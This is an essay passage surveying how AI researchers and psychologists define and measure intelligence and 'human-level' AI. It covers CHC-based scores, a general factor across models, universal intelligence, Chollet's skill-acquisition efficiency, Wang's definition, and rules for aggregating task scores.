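GPT-4 gets full marks for working memory in text and none for reasoning, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. This illustrates the problem with using human tests on machines. The CHC abilities were derived from correlations between people's test scores, and machines' abilities may not group in the same way.

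Both models also score zero for storing new memories, which the authors call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They say that developers disguise this weakness by giving models very long inputs, and disguise unreliable recall by letting models search external documents. They call both workarounds "capability contortions". Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of tools, and compares testing a model without its usual tools to testing a literate person while forbidding her to write anything down. Which view is better depends on what the score is for. A diary is a poor substitute for memory if a researcher is studying a patient's brain, but an employer may not mind how a worker remembers her appointments.

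Critics have focused on the total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls it a flat checklist. He imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories. It would still earn nine points for speed, and he asks whether a system that retains nothing could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to averaging and quotes GPT-5's total as 58%, perhaps from another version.

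*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits CHC with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that supporters of a particular model can't revise the list to suit that model. But they can still choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what memory aids to allow.

The weights within each ability also affect what the score measures. English usage, including spelling and punctuation, is worth 3% of the total. Planning is worth 1%, and so is adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on adaptation, yet a model that went from complete failure at it to mastery would gain only one point. The score therefore gives little weight to analysing, as the three-part definition uses the term. It also isn't meant to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. The paper uses the separate term "Recursive AI" for a system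 that can carry out all of AI research by itself, and notes that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its total is no guide to current models.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

Hendrycks and colleagues test machines for abilities identified in people. Krakauer instead looks for a general factor across AI models, treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He calls the resulting factor *G*.

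His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies rarely run every benchmark on every model, so more than half of the scores are missing. Eight benchmarks had enough overlapping results for him to compare them in pairs. All 28 correlations were positive and averaged 0.82. For his main analysis he used the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people.

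Part of this comes from progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate. Mixing six-year-olds with adults in an analysis would inflate *g* for the same reason. Krakauer therefore estimated how each benchmark's scores rose with release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the trend. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, which is his most convincing result. It agrees reasonably well with an earlier study by David Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They suggested calling this factor artificial general achievement, because it resembled crystallised intelligence more than fluid reasoning.

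Krakauer bases the "rise and fall" in his title on a comparison between periods. On the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to companies specialising, for instance in models that write code or reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the share fell further to 64% after September 2024, but he had only four models for that period and could not confirm a second factor.

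He calls the decline real, but the evidence is thin. Each of the two main periods contains only seven models. When he shuffled the later period's scores to remove any real correlation, the first component still accounted for about 58% or more of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. A share of 77% is clearly above chance, but with so few models it could easily be several points too high or too low. Correlations can also weaken without models specialising, because scores near the top of a benchmark leave little room for models to differ.

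Krakauer then removes the general component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another, but much of the pattern probably results from the calculation itself. His component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, and if the remainders vary by similar amounts across benchmarks, their average correlation must be about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he reports. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science, as does school arithmetic with programming. He labels the second pair "execution", meaning following a procedure step by step rather than carrying out a plan in the world.

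One can also ask whether *G* is a cause or a summary. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that models' capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used to train them. A company that spends more on training tends to get a model that is better at most things, so a large part of *G* may reflect training budgets.

*G* also doesn't show where human level is. Krakauer sets the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, at 100, so *G*, like IQ, is a position within a group, and this group includes no people. He could add people who had taken the same benchmarks, but if their scores correlated in a different pattern from the models' scores, the same value of *G* would mean different things for a person and a machine.

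## How AI researchers define intelligence

IQ and Krakauer's *G* both rank a test-taker within a group. Such a ranking is awkward for machines, because the group changes with every new model and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, AI researchers who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted an absolute measure, which would give a machine the same score regardless of what other machines existed.

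In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list some 70 definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers, and identify three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

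Many of the 70 definitions mention learning, but Legg and Hutter's own doesn't. They argue that learning is implicit, because an agent needs it to succeed in many different environments. That seems right as long as the agent doesn't know beforehand which environment it will face. This argument doesn't apply to the three-part definition, because that definition doesn't require breadth. A machine that could only repair gears would meet it, at least for gears.

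### From a sentence to a formula

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) expresses the definition mathematically. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. She keeps both coins if she is right and gets nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, her best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change her guess.

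Nobody explains the goal to the agent, so it has to discover what earns rewards. Legg and Hutter took this idea from research on animals, where an experimenter can't describe a task and has to reward the right behaviour instead. They acknowledge that an animal that fails may be unable to solve the task or may never have understood it. In terms of the three-part definition, the score therefore mixes analysing with solving, and it also includes executing, because only actions earn rewards. The paralysed physicist would not score lower, however, because every agent in the mathematical set-up can send any permitted action.

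Agents are harder to compare when they earn rewards at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter address this by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early rewards count relative to later ones.

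The measure covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. An environment's complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This quantity is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a trillion coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. An agent's universal intelligence is

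*Υ* = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*,

where *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, X with a complexity of 2 bits and Y with a complexity of 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, while agent B expects 0.5 in X and 1.0 in Y. Their scores are

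A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.228

B: 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.156.

B has the better plain average, but A leads because X counts eight times as much as Y.

### What the weights favour

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it only plays chess. They rank it below a crude program that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. That program would lose every game of chess, but it would get some reward in many environments. This fits the common view that a chess computer is skilled but not generally intelligent.

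*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the emphasis on simple environments makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Designing a better computer chip is surely more complex still, so succeeding or failing at it would make no visible difference to the score. Legg and Hutter can reply that an agent with a very high score must learn well in general, and so would do reasonably well in many complex environments. That may be true near the top of the scale, but it doesn't help much in comparing two agents with lower scores.

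Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Test designers mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap, because the razor is a rule for guessing which explanation is true, and someone could accept it without agreeing that success in a simple world counts for more than success in a complicated one.

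### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Drawing a circle takes one short command in a language that has a command for circles and many lines in one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. Switching to another machine changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant would be harmless in much of mathematics, but it matters here because it appears in an exponent. A 100-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

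Even a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose that another reference machine needs 5 bits to describe X and only 2 to describe Y. The weights change places, and the scores become

A: 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/4 ≈ 0.053

B: 0.5 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/4 ≈ 0.266.

B is now far ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how much the choice of machine can affect the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. Choosing a different machine can bring its score arbitrarily close to the minimum,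 or bring the score of any computable policy, however stupid, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter consider an agent that only ever presses the left button. They choose a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but never gives another reward once the agent presses anything else. This world has so much weight on that machine that pressing left is nearly always the best policy. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", which is a notable concession because Hutter helped propose it.

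Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, so the result doesn't show that the score is useless in practice. But that defence needs a rule for telling natural reference machines from contrived ones, and Leike and Hutter see no sign of one.

### A score that nobody can calculate

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without reaching it. They also say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

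Legg and Hutter distinguish defining intelligence from testing for it, and compare intelligence to randomness. One standard definition of a random sequence also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, but statisticians can still check a sequence for many particular patterns. Passing those checks doesn't define randomness, because someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A tester could similarly try an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments, using a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that takes running time into account.

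This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't establish where human level is. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. But much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as highly as people.

### Chollet: why skill alone doesn't count

François Chollet thinks that a universal scale is the wrong aim. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a researcher could find a general factor of fitness. But the fittest athlete on Earth would die at once on Venus, because her fitness covers only the kinds of things that human bodies do. Chollet argues that human minds are specialised in the same way. For example, people are good at finding a short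 route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. His argument is a good reason not to use Legg and Hutter's scale to judge machines meant for human tasks, though it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, who can accept that people might score poorly on it.

Chollet also rejects skill as a measure of intelligence, because developers can increase a program's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge. If a programmer works out the answer to an IQ question and writes a program that prints it, the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with the answer on it. They can also supply more data. A program could store game situations together with good moves and, in each new situation, copy the move from the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but mastering one game would not make it better prepared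 for the next.

He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow had expressed a similar idea, calling intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity".

### The terms of Chollet's measure

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skill program it produces, and attributes intelligence only to the learner. The learner practises a task and generates the program, a frozen set of abilities that then has to handle new situations on its own. In AlphaZero, for example, the training procedure is the learner and the finished chess player is the skill program.

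For one task and one course of practice, the central quantity is

*GD* / (*P* + *E*).

All three terms are fractions of the length of the solution, the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *P* stands for priors, the part of the solution that the learner has before practising. *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the learner gets from practice. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the part of the solution still missing when the learner's starting state is combined with the shortest program that handles all the practice situations perfectly.

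Suppose a solution is 100 bits long. Two pupils start with 10 bits, so *P* is 0.1 for both. The practice questions contain another 40, and the pupils have to supply the last 50 themselves, so *GD* is 0.5. The quick pupil absorbs each hint the first time, so her *E* is 0.4 and she scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow pupil needs to see many hints again, and a repeated hint counts as new until she absorbs it. If that raises her *E* to 0.9, she scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A calculator with the whole solution built in has nothing left to generalise, so its *GD* and score are both zero. If the exam only repeats the practice questions, *GD* is zero for everyone.

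The full measure combines many tasks and many possible courses of practice:

average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)].

*θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task, and *ω* is the value we place on reaching it. The sum covers only the courses of practice that bring the learner to that level, each weighted by its probability *p*. A learner who succeeds after half of the possible courses therefore gets about half the score of one who always succeeds. The average covers all tasks in the scope, and whoever uses the measure has to choose that scope and the values.

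*GD* also differs from Legg and Hutter on simplicity. Suppose a teacher labels the number −0.75 "false" and the number 0.15 "true". The short rule "true above zero" fits both. If the teacher then labels −0.1 "true", the rule fails, but a pupil who remembered both numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. Chollet concludes that the shortest program that fits past examples may discard information that would be useful later. The teacher could equally have labelled −0.1 "false", so the example shows only that the simplest rule can fail, not that it usually does.

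### What did the model know beforehand?

*P* is probably the hardest term to measure. Like universal intelligence, it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet also considers it impractical to quantify all of a system's prior knowledge, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He bases his account of human prior knowledge on developmental psychology, which suggests that babies have built-in expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He designed the original ARC puzzles to require as little other knowledge as possible.

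Language models are difficult to fit into this scheme. We can't infer *P* from the size of a model's training set, because only knowledge relevant to the task counts. A model trained on a million novels might start a puzzle about coloured grids with almost no useful knowledge, while one trained on a few thousand similar puzzles might start with most of the solution. To find *P*, we would have to know how much of each solution the weights already contain. Chollet's 2019 paper advises against using such a test on systems with more extensive prior knowledge than the test assumes. Read strictly, this advice seems to exclude every large language model, although testers now routinely give them the ARC puzzles.

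Researchers often measure efficiency as performance relative to cost instead. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in this kind of efficiency. Chollet mentions that a learner might also save computing, time and energy, but he leaves these out of his formula. A cheap model that had memorised the answers would look excellent on cost but should score zero on his measure. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, which comes closer to counting experience but leaves *P* unmeasured.

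*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as questions and answers, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An old surgeon, for example, may learn new techniques slowly but still be able to diagnose a patient whose symptoms baffle her quick-witted students. The three-part definition favours the surgeon, while Chollet's favours the students. Most people would probably call all of them intelligent. Chollet allows for this, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

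*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that a benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles. It also notes that his definition leaves open whether doing well at tasks set by others is enough to count as intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 partly address the first objection because they require exploration as well as abstraction. The second objection also applies to the three-part definition.

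### Wang: coping with too little

Chollet rates systems as more intelligent when they need less information. Wang instead defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems it faces.

Having too few resources is a stronger condition than having limited resources. A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for every task it accepts. Under Wang's condition, the system has finite speed and memory, new tasks can arrive at any moment and under time pressure, and some will be ones nobody prepared it for. The cyclist would be in this position if her brakes began to make a squeal she had never heard before when she had four minutes to catch a train. She couldn't examine every possible cause, so she would check the one her experience suggested and ride on.

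Even if she turns out to be wrong, Wang would still count her behaviour as adaptive, because adapting means using past experience to deal with the future, and the future may not resemble the past. Legg and Hutter agree that bad luck shouldn't count against an agent. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn, and hands it over if you say "yes". After a dozen notes, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, even if he secretly plans to shoot you when you say it for the thirteenth note. The three-part definition doesn't allow for bad luck, since it requires a solution that works.

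### Intelligence as a difference in kind

Universal intelligence assigns a score to every agent, including one that acts at random. Wang, by contrast, holds that some systems have no intelligence. He treats fixed ability, which people usually call instinct in animals and computation in machines, as the opposite of intelligence. In his view, an ordinary program has no intelligence because it follows a procedure that somebody worked out in advance, and making it faster or more accurate doesn't change this. Intelligence is therefore a particular way of dealing with problems, and a system can solve more problems without becoming more intelligent.

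Intelligent systems can still differ in how intelligent they are. Wang thinks animals implement the relevant principles only partially, which makes them less intelligent than people. But his definition has no unit for measuring these differences, so it is better for deciding whether a system is intelligent than how intelligent it is.

Wang's reasoning program, NARS, illustrates his definition. It divides its time among competing tasks according to their priority and revises its beliefs as new experience arrives. It may work through the same problem differently the second time and reach a different answer, because its experience has changed in between. Wang accepts that a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient when the environment hardly changes. An intelligent system, as he defines it, can therefore perform worse than an unintelligent one, so his definition is a poor guide to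 what a machine can do.

Legg and Hutter object to including resource limits in a definition of intelligence, so they also disagree with Muehlhauser, who divides by resources. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually admire someone for checking every possibility and picking the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. The rat is a good argument against dividing by brain size, but it doesn't count against Wang's definition, which doesn't divide by anything. Under his definition, both the rat and the person can qualify as intelligent, since both have too little time and knowledge for the problems they face.

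Wang also argues that his definition rules out superintelligence. He says that people who understand the principles of intelligence well enough to build them into a machine will still be able to comprehend the machine, even if it is more powerful than they are at certain problems. His conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Deep Blue's engineers understood how it chose its moves, and they still couldn't have beaten it. A machine might follow the same principles as a person but have a million times the memory, and whether to call it superintelligent would then be mostly a question of what the word means.

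### Four definitions and four cases

The three definitions and the three-part definition agree about some systems but disagree sharply about others, most of all a complete table of replies such as Block's machine. Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how an agent works, so it would count a gigantic table as intelligent if the table succeeded in a wide range of environments. Block's table covers only typed conversation, which might not be a wide enough range. For Chollet and Wang, the table's contents hardly matter because somebody fixed every answer in advance.

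A chimpanzee that drags a crate under hanging fruit and climbs up has analysed a problem, solved it and executed the solution. It counts as intelligent under all four definitions, though only for a limited range of problems. Chollet notes that people largely share their innate knowledge with other primates, so by his rules it may be easier to compare a chimpanzee fairly with a person than to do the same for a language model.

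Current language-model agents are the hardest case for Wang's definition. Their weights normally stay fixed after release, so their abilities look fixed in Wang's sense. But an agent can keep notes and change its approach during a task, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. If adapting within a task is enough, the agent meets the definition for as long as its notes last. If Wang requires changes that persist from one task to the next, whether the agent qualifies depends on what memory its builders have added. Chollet's formula doesn't require such persistence, because it assumes for simplicity that a learner starts afresh on every task.

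| Case | Three-part definition | Universal intelligence | Efficiency in acquiring skill (Chollet) | Adaptation with too little (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Executes; solves only if a correct answer is enough | Very low, because it succeeds in few environments | Zero, because the solution is built in | None, because its ability is fixed |
| Complete table of replies | Executes; solves only if a correct answer is enough | High if its replies succeed in many environments | Zero, because every answer is built in | None, because every reply is fixed |
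| Chimpanzee | Intelligent about some practical problems | Some, but nobody knows the score | Some, over fewer tasks than a person | Intelligent, to a lower degree than a person |
| Current language-model agent | Intelligent about many stated problems | Probably far above the calculator, but nobody knows the score | Some, but the amount depends on unknown prior knowledge | Unclear; depends on whether adapting within a task is enough |

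Only Chollet's approach contains a human reference point. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave people out. Wang requires a definition to fit a normal person, but this sets no level for machines to reach. The three-part definition mentions neither people nor particular problems. Chollet's formula doesn't mention people either, but he wants its users to fill in human tasks, values and innate knowledge. He would then compare how much experience a machine and a person need to reach the same skill. He uses two different human standards, since the tasks are those a typical human can learn, but the skill to be reached is that of a human expert.

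## Which humans, which tasks and at what cost: fixing "human level"

Some AI researchers have rejected the question of when human-level AI will arrive. Pat Hayes said he did not accept the notion of human-level intelligence as meaningful, William Uther that the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy that the concept was not well formed. Muehlhauser, who quotes all three, points out that engineers made progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on what one was. One borderline case was a modified 1955 Studebaker that could detect obstacles with sound waves and brake for them, but could steer itself only if someone had programmed every turn beforehand. He is right that research can go ahead without a definition, but nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI without one.

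Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, explains what the phrase leaves out. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, so "human" is not a definite standard. Nor is there any agreement on which tasks to include, how to combine scores on them or what resources to allow. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition. That seems right about the bare phrase, but his list of gaps is also a list of choices that would fill them:

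- a comparator, which is the person, group or institution that the machine has to match
- a set of tasks
- an aggregation rule, which turns scores on many tasks into one verdict
- limits on cost and speed

Suppose a machine translates Hungarian into English. Most adults know no Hungarian, so the machine easily beats the median adult, but it may lose to a professional translator. It may be better than the professional at menus but worse at poems, or better on average but still make one disastrous mistake in every contract. It may take a second per page, or a week and a million dollars. The same machine can therefore count as human-level or not, depending on which people we compare it with, which texts we test it on, how we weigh its mistakes, and how much time and money we allow it.

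### Which humans?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This corresponds to "Competent AGI", one of five levels that Morris and colleagues defined in 2024. Systems at the lowest level, Emerging, are about as good as an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The word "skilled" makes a large difference, because a Competent translator of Hungarian has to do at least as well as half of the people who can translate Hungarian, whereas a machine could match the median adult without knowing any Hungarian.

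Headline figures can obscure which human standard a machine is being compared with. A machine that scored 60% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would be well below ARC Prize's human figure of 100% but above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester.

A machine can also be compared with an institution. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Their minimum benchmark is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and they expect an ASI to do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that equalled a human expert in every field would fall between their AGI and their ASI, even though no person has ever been an expert in every field.

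In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that an agent combining the specialised programs of 2020 would have outperformed any individual on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. One person can learn only a few fields and can't copy her skills into somebody else, while a machine can hold many programs at once. His conclusion depends on whether the machine is compared with one person or with humanity. It also depends on the tasks, since "all possible problems" includes a vast number that nobody has any reason to solve.

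Human level also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913, and defends it by saying that most people can't either. Most people could do it with a pencil, and anyone could with a calculator. METR dealt with this by generally giving its human professionals the same tools as the AI agents.

If people may use whatever tools exist, the standard rises as technology improves. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do things that a whole office could not have done in 1950. A claim about human level therefore needs a date, just as an IQ score does. Genewein and colleagues point out that, if any tool is allowed, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task. To avoid this, they limit their imaginary experts to the technology available in 2010, and they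 compare AGI with individuals living today. They also consider calling a system an ASI once a large group of people can add nothing to its performance, but decide against it because people with AI assistance could go on contributing for a long time, which might make the bar much higher.

### Are people general?

Researchers often use "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably, which assumes that human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Chollet does, that it isn't. The paper holds that evolution made people very good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are harder for computers than chess, which feels hard to us. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the best chess player in history, yet programs that are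 not especially difficult to write can beat him. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

Yampolskiy quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The optic nerve carries signals from the eye to the brain along about a million fibres. Suppose a surgeon rearranged a baby's fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A computer that knew the new order could restore the picture at once.

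Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have unlimited time or memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer about what people can actually do, but Hassabis and Musk are talking about what a brain could do in principle, so both sides can be right.

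The argument is persuasive against the word "general", but much less so against "human-level". LeCun himself says, in another remark that Yampolskiy quotes, that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but not about artificial general intelligence. If people are specialists, matching them means matching them on a particular range of tasks, and someone still has to specify those tasks.

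### Which tasks?

MIRI's *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four tests in what it takes to be increasing order of difficulty.

- **Turing test.** MIRI uses the expected terms of the $100,000 Loebner Prize, under which a program had to convince half the judges that it was human in a 30-minute conversation involving sound and pictures.
- **Coffee test.** A robot enters an ordinary American house and makes coffee, which includes finding the machine and working out what its buttons do.
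- **Robot college student test.** A robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as human students and earns a degree.
- **Employment test.** A machine has to be able to do economically important jobs. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed this one.

The order depends on the kind of machine. A language model with no body could write all the essays for a degree and still be unable to pick up a coffee cup.

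A test with few tasks is easy to run, but a machine may pass it without the broader ability it is meant to reveal. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976 Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Newell's group had allowed for this possibility, comparing it to the wheel, which works quite differently from a leg but is extremely effective. MIRI describes Google's early driverless cars as a similar case, because the company had mapped almost every road in great detail.

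The employment test is much harder to pass by a trick, because it covers so many tasks. MIRI suggests listing important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, but doubts that any one person could pass them all. An unusually able person might pass almost any one of the exams if she spent her life training for it. The standard of comparison has therefore changed from one person to something more like the whole workforce.

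Nilsson held that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. But he wanted researchers to aim for a system that could *learn* any of thousands of jobs, rather than build a separate machine for each. By that standard, a machine that can't yet do plumbing may still be human-level if it can learn to, just as an intelligent 18-year-old may not know how to do plumbing. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopt his goal because they think people vary too much for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure to be practical.

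Goldfeder and colleagues use the same distinction to sort existing definitions into those about doing tasks and those about learning them. They prefer learning, because the time a machine takes to master a new task is a clear measure. They object that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, would commit testers to an ever-growing list of tasks. This difficulty is real, but testing for learning doesn't remove it. Testers still have to choose what the machine should learn, since it may learn some skills, such as languages, much faster than others, such as plumbing.

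*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes something like part of an employment test. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI models' work on more than 6,000 tasks taken from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 leading models will succeed between 88% and 97% of the time on most of the text-based tasks.

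The choice of tasks and the pass mark both limit what these figures mean. All the tasks involve text and suit a language model, so they leave out the physical parts of a job. The 2030 forecast is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", which may be well below what the median worker produces. Machines could therefore reach a 97% success rate while doing most of these tasks worse than most workers do.

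### How to combine the scores

Suppose a tester has chosen a comparator and ten abilities, and scores the machine on each ability. A score of 1, called parity, means the machine equals the comparator, 2 means it is twice as good, and so on. The machine scores 3 on seven abilities, 1 on two and 0.2 on the last. Whether it is human-level depends on her rule for combining the ten scores.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Human-level? |
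|---|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 1 | (7 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 0.2) / 10 | 2.32 | Yes |
| The geometric mean is at least 1 | (3⁷ × 1² × 0.2)^(1/10) | 1.84 | Yes |
| Most abilities reach parity | 9 out of 10 | 90% | Yes |
| The lowest score is at least 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

In an average, a strength can make up for any number of weaknesses. A calculator that did arithmetic a billion times as fast as a person and scored zero on the other nine abilities would average 100 million. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give the calculator zero. But high scores can still offset a very low score if it isn't zero. The machine in the table would keep a geometric mean above 1 unless its worst score fell below about 0.0005.

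A tester can also cap each score at parity before averaging. Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar when they award at most 10% for each of their ten abilities. With a cap, the machine in the table scores (9 × 1 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.92, which looks close to human level but is still below it. A capped average reaches 1 only if every ability does, so it sets the same bar for human level as the lowest score. Its advantage is that it also rises when any ability below parity improves.

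Majumdar describes another rule, which scores a system by the highest level it reaches on a stated share of tasks. If the ten abilities count equally, the machine scores 1 when the share is 90% and 0.2 when it is 95%. If the tester raises the weak ability's weight from 10% to 11%, the machine reaches parity on only 89% of the tasks and fails the 90% version too. Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its claim to be AGI. This is a good reason to distrust a verdict that a system only just earns, though a tester can check for this sensitivity by trying several sets of weights.

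The best rule for combining scores across tasks depends on how people will use the machine. If the tasks are separate, an employer can give the machine those it does well and hire people for the rest, so an average or a count is informative. If the tasks depend on one another, the lowest score matters most. A pilot who navigates three times as well as her colleagues but can't land a plane can't do the job, even though her average score may be higher than theirs.

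### Does a jagged profile have a level?

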